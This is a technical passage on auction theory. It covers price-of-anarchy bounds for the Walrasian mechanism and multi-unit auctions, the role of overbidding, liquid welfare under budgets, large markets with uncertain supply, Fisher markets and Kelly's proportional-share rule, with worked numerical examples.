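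Sellers may also want shorter reports, because an XOS valuation can require very many lists and finding the best division for XOS reports can take too much computing time. The bounds still hold if the seller accepts only simpler reports, as long as these include all additive ones. A buyer can then take the list that gives $O_i$ its full value and bid half the listed amount on each item in $O_i$. These bids total at most half the true value of any bundle and exactly half the true value of $O_i$, and the proof needs only these two properties.

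If buyers have XOS valuations but submit gross-substitutes reports, the bound is again $4 + 2\gamma$, because the charges depend only on the reports. A simpler reporting format can therefore improve the guarantee. But buyers need to know $O_i$ to choose their bids, so extending the bound to Bayes-Nash equilibria requires independent values.

If the seller accepts only additive reports, the Walrasian mechanism becomes a set of second-price item auctions at the lowest clearing prices and first-price item auctions at the highest. The lowest clearing prices are then also the VCG payments, so the bound is $2 + \gamma$. Without overbidding, $\gamma = 0$ and the bound is 2, the same as the bound from 2008.

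### When overbidding beats the truth

Overbidding never helps in a second-price auction of one item, but it can in the Walrasian mechanism. The appendix of the 2013 preprint by Babaioff and colleagues shows this with an example in which three items are for sale at the lowest clearing prices.

- Buyer K values item 1 at 4, and also wants either item 2 or item 3, worth 2 each.
- Buyer L wants either item 1 or item 2, worth 2 each.
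- Buyer N wants only item 3, worth 1.

If everyone is truthful, K gets items 1 and 3, L gets item 2, and N gets nothing, for a welfare of 8. An extra copy of any item would raise welfare to 9, because the buyers could rearrange their items so that N got item 3. Each item therefore costs 1. K pays 2 for a bundle worth 6 and has a utility of 4.

If K reports that item 3 is worth 3 instead of 2, the division stays the same and reported welfare rises to 9. An extra copy of item 2 would now add nothing to reported welfare. If K took it and gave item 3 to N, N's gain of 1 would only offset K's reported loss of 1. The same is true of an extra copy of item 1, which would go to L so that K could have item 2.

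| | K is truthful | K overstates item 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of item 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Price of item 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Price of item 3 | 1 | 1 |
| K's payment for items 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| K's true utility | 4 | 5 |

The preprint gives K's utility after the overbid as 6, but K pays 1 for item 3 at the preprint's prices, so the utility is 5. The error does not affect the comparison, since 5 is still more than 4. K cannot get more than 5 from any report, because N would take item 3 at any price below 1, and K would have to outbid L to win items 1 and 2 together.

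By claiming a strong preference for item 3, K hides a willingness to switch to item 2. That willingness connected N's demand for item 3 to the prices of the other two items. K could also have hidden this willingness without overbidding, by reporting the true values of items 1 and 3 and no interest in item 2. The prices would again be 0, 0 and 1, and K's utility would be 5.

The preprint concludes from the example that overbidding is not always weakly dominated. The example shows that overbidding can do better than reporting truthfully. But another report does equally well here, so further comparisons are needed to show that no report without overbidding is always at least as good. The preprint leaves open whether all reports above some level of exposure are dominated. If they were, ruling out dominated reports would be enough to guarantee a fixed share of welfare.

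### What a market designer can learn from 25 percent

A designer can rely on the guarantee without knowing how many buyers will come or how their values are distributed. The guarantee also shows that overbidding is a danger. With a single item, charging the highest clearing price would prevent the bullying equilibrium, because the winner would have to pay its bid of 10.

Welfare can be much higher than the guaranteed quarter. In Kagel and Levin's uniform-price auctions, people achieved more than 97 percent of the possible welfare. The worst known equilibria without overbidding achieve half. The bounds of 2 and 4 in the table are upper limits on the loss, and the worst known example is the same for both, so the table doesn't show that VCG loses half as much as the Walrasian mechanism.

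With four or fewer buyers, selling the whole stock as a single lot in a second-price auction has a guarantee at least as good. Buyers have no reason to lie, and the one who values the entire stock most gets everything. With $n$ buyers, the best division can't be worth more than $n$ times the winner's value, so the auction achieves at least $1/n$ of the best welfare, which is 50 percent for two buyers and 25 percent for four. But with a hundred buyers who each want a different item, the auction might achieve only 1 percent, while the Walrasian guarantee is still 25 percent.

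The theorem allows equilibria with no revenue, so it guarantees nothing to a seller who needs money. It also assumes that the whole stock is for sale, so it doesn't cover markets like that of the farmer and the winemaker. The slides list markets with strategic sellers and buyers with limited budgets as open problems.

The restriction on valuations also matters. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) gives an example with $m$ items in which buyers want bundles only as a whole and winners pay their bids. Each of $m$ small buyers values a different item at 1, and two large buyers each value the full set at 1. If both large buyers bid 1 and the small buyers bid nothing, a large buyer wins and welfare is 1 instead of $m$. No small buyer can profitably outbid the large ones alone, although together they easily could. The market therefore keeps only $1/m$ of the best welfare, which is a hundredth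 when there are 100 items.

A guarantee about equilibria is of limited use if buyers cannot find an equilibrium. *Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission* (2015) cites proofs that finding equilibria is computationally hard in some item auctions, and that even no-regret learning can be hard when buyers want one item each. A Walrasian buyer who can report a full valuation has an easier task, because the bound of 4 only requires the buyer to do as well as they would by reporting half that valuation.

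## Tighter bounds and the conditions they need, 2012 to 2026

Babaioff and colleagues placed the price of anarchy of the Walrasian mechanism between 2 and 4, assuming that bidders do not overbid. Researchers have come much closer to an exact answer for identical units sold at a uniform price, but their figures range from 1.58 to 3.15, partly because they have defined "no overbidding" differently.

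### Three rules against overbidding

Markakis and Telelis use the strictest rule, under which nobody bids more for a unit than it adds to the value of what they already have. They prove that equilibria with known values, no randomization and no dominated bids achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. This bound is almost exact, because for any number of units $k \ge 9$ they found markets where the ratio of best to equilibrium welfare is $1/(1-1/e+2/k)$, which is 1.53 for 100 units.

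In many real auctions, though, bidders name only one price and a maximum quantity. Someone who values a first unit at 10 and a second at 4 might then bid 7 each for two units, which breaks the strict rule because 7 exceeds the second unit's value. De Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues (2013), in *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions*, therefore allow any bids whose total for the first $s$ units is at most the bidder's value for $s$ units, for every $s$. A bidder who follows this rule cannot lose money.

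The weaker rule permits worse equilibria. Suppose ten units are for sale. One buyer needs a single unit and values it at 10, while another values each unit at 1. The first buyer bids 1 on each of the ten units and the second bids nothing. The first buyer gets all ten for free, and the second cannot gain, because winning any unit would raise the price to 1. Welfare is 10, but it would be 19 if the first buyer took one unit and the second took nine. With $k$ units the ratio is $2 - 1/k$. De Keijzer and colleagues also proved that the ratio never exceeds 3.146, even if buyers bid at random or know only the distributions of the others' values.

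Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, restrict bids even less. A buyer's bids on the units it wins must not exceed the value of those units on average, but its other bids are unrestricted. For auctions where each bidder names one price and one quantity, they prove that the price of anarchy is exactly 2.188, so equilibrium welfare is at least 45.7 percent of the best possible. The same bound holds for long-run average welfare when buyers use no-regret learning.

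### The same bids with different values behind them

One set of bids shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose 119 units are for sale, and a large buyer values each at 1. Ten small buyers each bid for ten units. Small buyer $i$ bids $10i/(19+10i)$ per unit, so their bids rise from 0.34 to 0.84. The large buyer asks for 19 units. Together the buyers ask for exactly 119 units, so no bid loses and the price is zero.

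The large buyer would have to outbid some of the small buyers to get more units, and it would then pay the highest bid it displaced for every unit it bought.

| Units the large buyer takes | Price per unit | Large buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 29 | 0.345 | 19 |
| 39 | 0.513 | 19 |
| 69 | 0.725 | 19 |
| 119 | 0.840 | 19 |

The large buyer would gain less from any quantity between these, so it has no reason to change its bid. The small buyers cannot do better either, provided that they value ten free units at least as much as any other number.

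The small buyers might bid this way because each of their ten units is worth what they bid for it. Or each buyer might need only one unit, worth ten times the bid, and spread that value over ten units. The strict rule forbids this second kind of bidding, but the weaker rules allow it.

| | Small buyers value all ten units | Small buyers need only one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the small buyers get | 68.9 | 68.9 |
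| Value of what the large buyer gets | 19 | 19 |
| Welfare in equilibrium | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Best division | Large buyer takes all 119 | Large buyer takes 109, small buyers one each |
| Best welfare | 119 | 177.9 |
| Ratio | 1.35 | 2.02 |

If the small buyers want all their units, they lose the value of any units that move to the large buyer, but if each needs only one, nearly all the units can move without loss to them.

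With many more units and small buyers, the blocks of ten blur into a smooth curve. Let $a$ be the share of the stock that the large buyer takes for free. Taking a larger share $x$ would push the price up to $1 - a/x$, and the small buyers' winning bids add up to

$$\int_a^1 \Big(1-\frac{a}{x}\Big)\,\mathrm{d}x = 1 - a + a\ln a$$

per unit of stock. When the small buyers value all their units, the ratio is

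$$\frac{1}{1 + a\ln a},$$

which is largest at $a = 1/e$, where it equals 1.58. When they need only one each, it is

$$\frac{2 - a + a\ln a}{1 + a\ln a},$$

which is largest at $a \approx 0.159$, where it equals 2.188. As $a$ approaches zero, this ratio approaches 2, as in the example with one buyer who needs a single unit.

Kroll and colleagues adapted their worst case from a 2019 paper by Georgios Birmpas and others, who had found the same figure, 2.188, for equilibria without randomization when bidders may name a different price for each unit.

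### Why 2.188 is also an upper limit

The proof again relies on what a buyer could get by changing its bid. If a buyer asks for $j$ units and offers their average value for each, it gains at least the value of $j$ units minus $j$ times the price at which rivals would give them up. Kroll and colleagues consider buyers who choose $j$ partly at random. If the best division gives a buyer less than a share $a$ of the stock, the buyer asks for about that amount. Buyers who should get a larger share sometimes ask for less, because a smaller quantity may be available at a much lower price.

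The proof also measures competition more precisely. De Keijzer and colleagues treat all the winning bids as obstacles to each buyer, including the buyer's own. Kroll and colleagues count only the rivals' winning bids, plus what the buyer already pays. The price of anarchy is then at most

$$\frac{\max\{\ln(1/a),\; 2-a\}}{1-a}$$

for any $a$ between 0 and 1. This is smallest when the two terms in the maximum are equal, again at $a \approx 0.159$, where it is 2.188. Kroll and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with finding this proof from their directions and an earlier attempt, which they then checked and rewrote.

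When bidders name a separate price for each unit and may randomize their bids, the exact figure is still unknown but lies between 2.188 and 3.146. The same range applies to buyers who know only the distributions of the others' values, because the new proof requires buyers to know each other's values. Less is known about buyers for whom a later unit may add more value than an earlier one. If two lots together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, De Keijzer and colleagues give upper bounds of 4 for separate prices and 6.29 for a single price.

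De Keijzer and colleagues found that when winners pay their own bids, every equilibrium with known values and no randomization is efficient. In these equilibria, all winning bids are equal, because a higher one would waste money. With private values, the price of anarchy is at most 1.58 if each additional unit adds no more value than the one before.

### From identical units to different goods

The example with 119 units also works in the ascending mechanism for different goods. Suppose the units are 119 different market stalls, and each buyer values the stalls equally. Each small buyer needs only one stall, and the buyers report the same demands as before. Their values and reports depend only on the number of stalls, and each additional stall adds no more value than the one before, so both satisfy gross substitutes. The lowest clearing prices are zero.

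The large buyer now has more ways to misreport, because it can claim to prefer particular stalls. But this does not help. Suppose some report wins it $x$ stalls, more than 19. The small buyers ask for 100 stalls in total, so some of them must get fewer than ten. Let $j$ be the highest-numbered of these. At most $j$ buyers fall short, by at most ten stalls each, so $x$ is at most $19+10j$. Buyer $j$ would demand another stall at any price below its bid, so each of the large buyer's stalls must cost at least $10j/(19+10j)$. The large buyer's gain is therefore at most

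$$x\cdot\frac{19}{19+10j} \;\le\; 19.$$

These reports are therefore an equilibrium, and no buyer overstates the value of any bundle. The ratio is 2.02, and larger versions of the example bring it arbitrarily close to 2.188. Equilibria of the ascending mechanism without overbidding can thus lose more than half of the best welfare, which the example with buyers H and J could not show. The price of anarchy for this mechanism lies between 2.188 and 4.

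VCG payments rule out this equilibrium. The large buyer could win all 119 stalls by paying the others' lost bids, which total 68.9, for a gain of 50.1. The price of anarchy under VCG is at most 2 when buyers don't overbid, so the ascending mechanism's worst case is strictly worse.

Like H and J, the small buyers could report truthfully at no risk. If they did, the large buyer could take 109 stalls for free.

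### Limited budgets

The bounds so far assume that every buyer can afford to pay what a bundle is worth to them. If some cannot, it may be impossible for any auction to give an item to the person who values it most. Kroll and colleagues therefore measure *liquid welfare*, which counts each buyer's value only up to that buyer's budget. A buyer with a budget of 1 who wins an item worth 10 adds 1 to liquid welfare.

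| Auction | Price of anarchy without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units, winners pay their bids | 1.58 | 2.188 |
| Identical units, uniform price | 2.188 | 2.188 |
| Separate item auctions, first price | 1.58 | 2.188 |
| Separate item auctions, second price | 2 | 2 |

In the auctions of identical units, each bidder again names one price and one quantity. The results for first-price item auctions assume XOS valuations. The uniform-price and second-price results also assume no overbidding on average, and each buyer's limit is now the smaller of value and budget.

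Budgets cause a loss in pay-as-bid auctions for much the same reason that small buyers who need only one unit do. Without budgets, a buyer must value the items it wins at least as much as it pays for them. A buyer with a budget may spend all of it on many items, even though one of them would already be worth that much. The others could then go to someone else without lowering that buyer's contribution to liquid welfare.

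In this model, a budget limits what a buyer spends on average. Suppose a buyer with a value of 10 and a budget of 1 faces a rival who bids 1 and wins ties. Always bidding 2 would exceed the budget, but bidding 2 half the time and 0 otherwise costs 1 on average and brings an average gain of 4. Similarly, in the proofs, a buyer who cannot afford an alternative bid makes it only often enough to stay within budget. A buyer with a strict limit on every payment could not do this.

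### Large auctions with an uncertain supply

As the copies of H and J showed, a bad equilibrium can survive in a market of any size if the numbers of items and buyers match exactly. Cole and Tao point out that bullying can also survive under this condition, and they prevent exact matches by making the supply random.

Their theorem covers buyers with gross-substitutes valuations who can each use at most $d$ items. The auction has size $L$ if, for every kind of good, no particular number of copies has a probability above $1/L$, whatever the supply of the other goods. Let $\zeta$ be a limit on any buyer's expected value for a single item, and $\rho$ the best expected welfare per buyer. With one kind of good, every equilibrium achieves at least a fraction

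$$1 - 3d(d+1)\,\frac{\zeta}{\rho}\; Y \Big\lceil \log_2 \frac1Y \Big\rceil, \qquad Y = \frac{2(d+2)}{L},$$

of the best expected welfare. The loss shrinks at the rate $(\log L)/L$, so the price of anarchy tends to 1. The result holds for known and private values, and for any clearing prices that the mechanism might choose.

Random supply helps by making it unlikely that a single buyer can raise the price. If a hundred copies of J each bid 1 for a left stall, the price is 1 when there are 99 or fewer left stalls and zero when there are 100 or more. A buyer like H who also wants a left stall can therefore raise the price only when there are exactly 100. If the number of left stalls is equally likely to be anything from 51 to 150, the chance of this is one in a hundred.

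The general proof uses the same idea. For a single good, the price can only fall as the number of copies rises. Prices above 1 don't matter to a buyer who values a copy at 1, and between 1 and 0 the price can drop by more than $\varepsilon$ at most $1/\varepsilon$ times. The supply is therefore unlikely to be within a few copies of such a drop. Away from these drops, a buyer who wants at most $d$ items can change the price by no more than about $(d+1)\varepsilon$.

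A buyer who reports truthfully can then expect nearly the value of their bundle in the best division, minus its current price. Adding this up over all buyers gives nearly the best welfare minus the seller's revenue, so by the usual smoothness argument, equilibrium welfare is nearly the best possible.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the possible price change but makes a large drop more likely. Balancing these two effects gives a loss of order $1/\sqrt L$, which Cole and Tao improve to $(\log L)/L$ with a finer argument.

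The guarantee can still be weak unless the market is very large. Suppose a million buyers each want one unit, worth 1 to them on average, and the number of units equals the number of heads in a million coin tosses. The most likely number has a probability of about 0.0008, so $L$ is about 1,250. The formula then guarantees only 54 percent of the best welfare. With 100 million buyers, it guarantees 93 percent. In such markets, $L$ grows with the square root of the number of buyers $N$, so the loss is of order $(\log N)/\sqrt N$.

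Having more kinds of goods weakens the guarantee. With $m$ kinds, the loss has an additional factor of $m$, and

$$Y = \frac{2m^2}{L}\binom{d+1+m}{m}.$$

If buyers want up to two items, $Y$ is $8/L$ with one kind of good and $360/L$ with three kinds. These are upper limits on the loss, so real losses may be far smaller.

Cole and Tao do not need to limit overbidding in equilibrium, because uncertain supply already makes bullying unreliable. They do limit it for buyers who are still learning, since those buyers could otherwise suffer very large losses. They also do not assume a highest possible value, so a few buyers may value an item at a thousand times the average, as long as each buyer's expected value is limited.

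The limit on demand is more restrictive. In the example with 119 units, the large buyer's demand grows with the stock, so the theorem does not apply. It also has little bearing on the large bidders in Treasury auctions.

### Buyers who must spend a fixed budget

Some buyers have no use for leftover money. A department may lose whatever it does not spend by the end of the year, and an advertiser may want to spend a campaign's entire budget. Economists model this as a *Fisher market*, named after Irving Fisher. Each buyer has a known budget and reports preferences, and the mechanism finds prices at which buyers spend all their money and the goods sell out.

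Suppose a market has one unit each of two goods and two buyers with budgets of 1. One buyer has utility $x^{0.8}y^{0.2}$ from $x$ units of the first good and $y$ of the second, and so spends 80 percent of the budget on the first good. The other has the opposite preferences. If both report truthfully, both prices are 1, and each buyer gets 80 percent of their preferred good and 20 percent of the other, for a utility of 0.606.

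The first buyer can gain by claiming to want to spend only 60 percent of the budget on the first good. Its price falls to 0.8, so the buyer still gets 75 percent of it, along with a third of the second good. This raises the buyer's utility by 5 percent, to 0.638. If both buyers misreport, in equilibrium each spends two thirds of the budget on their preferred good. Prices return to 1, and each buyer's utility is 0.580, which is 4.3 percent below the truthful outcome. With ten buyers of each kind, each spends 79 percent of the budget on the preferred good, and utility is only 0.03 percent below the truthful outcome.

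Cole and Tao define the size $L$ of a Fisher market as the total of all budgets divided by the largest one. With $m$ goods, total utility under truthful reports is at most

$$e^{m/L}$$

times total utility in any equilibrium. For ten goods and a thousand equal budgets, the possible loss is about 1 percent. With only two buyers and two goods, the bound allows a loss of 63 percent, far more than the 4.3 percent in the example.

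The theorem requires gross substitutes, utilities that double when a buyer gets twice as much of everything, and either linear utilities or a unique demand at any positive prices. Unlike the auction theorem, it does not require uncertain supply. It fails when buyers can use goods only in fixed proportions, and in some large markets of this kind the ratio is at least $m$.

Utilities have no natural common scale here, because money is worth nothing to the buyers once the market closes. Cole and Tao therefore scale each buyer's utility so that, in the truthful outcome, it is proportional to the buyer's budget. They also prove the same bound for a weighted geometric mean of utilities, where the choice of scale does not matter.

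They compare results with the truthful outcome instead of the highest possible total utility. Earlier research used the highest total and found losses of order $\sqrt n$ for $n$ buyers with linear utilities. But truthful reports can also produce losses of that size.

Suppose 100 buyers, each with a budget of 1, compete for ten goods, and each values the whole stock at 1. Ten specialists value only one good, each a different one. The other 90 buyers value all ten goods equally. Giving each specialist their good brings a total utility of 10. But every good costs 10, so a specialist can afford only a tenth of their good. The specialists' utilities add up to 1 and the others' to 0.9, for a total of 1.9.

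Everyone reported truthfully in this example, so the whole loss comes from dividing the money equally among people who value the goods very differently. In larger versions of the example, the ratio grows with $\sqrt n$. As Cole and Tao argue, there may be no prices that produce the division with the highest total value, so that division is too demanding a standard for measuring the harm from misreporting.

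They mention another measure, the most a single buyer can gain by misreporting. Other researchers have shown that in Fisher markets this gain is at most a small constant factor. But this limit does not measure how much everyone loses when all buyers misreport. In the example with two buyers, one could gain 5 percent by misreporting alone, yet both lost when both misreported.

### Sharing a good in proportion to payments

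A market designer can also reduce losses by limiting what buyers may report. In 1997, Frank Kelly proposed a rule for sharing the capacity of a communication network. For one divisible good, each buyer names an amount of money, pays it, and receives a share of the good equal to their share of the total payment. This is a Walrasian mechanism in which each buyer reports a single amount. A buyer who names $w$ asks for $w/p$ units at any price $p$, and the market for one unit clears when $p$ equals the total payment.

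Buyers still have a reason to hold back, because spending more raises the price. A buyer with a share $x$ stops when

$$v'(x)\,(1-x) = p,$$

where $v'(x)$ is the value of a little more of the good. A price-taker would stop only when $v'(x) = p$.

Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that equilibria with known values keep at least three quarters of the best welfare, if additional amounts of the good are never worth more than earlier ones. The worst case arises when each buyer values every part of the good equally. Suppose the highest value is 1 for the whole good, and that buyer gets a share $x$. The price is then $1-x$. Anyone else who buys must value the good at no less than its price, so welfare is at least

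$$x + (1-x)(1-x),$$

which is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. The best possible welfare is 1.

Curved value functions cannot give a lower worst-case ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare than straight-line ones. If each curve is replaced by its tangent at the buyer's equilibrium share, the same payments remain an equilibrium and the ratio does not rise.

Simple reports also prevent the low prices that Wilson found. If ten bidders all value an asset at 100, each gets a tenth under Kelly's rule and the price is 90. In Wilson's auction, the bidders could choose demand schedules that kept the price at 50. Kelly's rule does less well when budgets are tight. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nguyen Kim Thang that, with tight budgets, equilibria without randomization achieve at least half of the maximum liquid welfare, and that this bound is exact.

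Changing the payments can remove more of the loss. Let buyers still share the good in proportion to the amounts they name, but charge a buyer with share $x$

$$-s\ln(1-x),$$

where $s$ is the total that the others name. Naming a slightly larger amount now costs the buyer exactly $p$ for each additional unit of the good, where $p$ is the total of all the amounts. Everyone who buys therefore stops at $v'(x) = p$, and the equilibrium is efficient.

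For example, suppose two buyers share one unit. The larger buyer's marginal value is $4 - 2x$ and the smaller buyer's is $3 - 2x$, where $x$ is the buyer's own share.

| | Kelly's payments | Changed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Larger buyer's share | 57% | 75% |
| Smaller buyer's share | 43% | 25% |
| Welfare | 3.06 | 3.125 |
| Larger buyer's average price per unit | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Smaller buyer's average price per unit | 1.22 | 2.16 |

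The changed payments achieve the maximum welfare, but the smaller buyer pays almost twice as much per unit as the larger one. There is also no equilibrium when one buyer should get the entire good. The others would then name zero, and that buyer could win everything by naming any positive amount, however small. But if that amount were small enough, another buyer would want to name a positive amount too.
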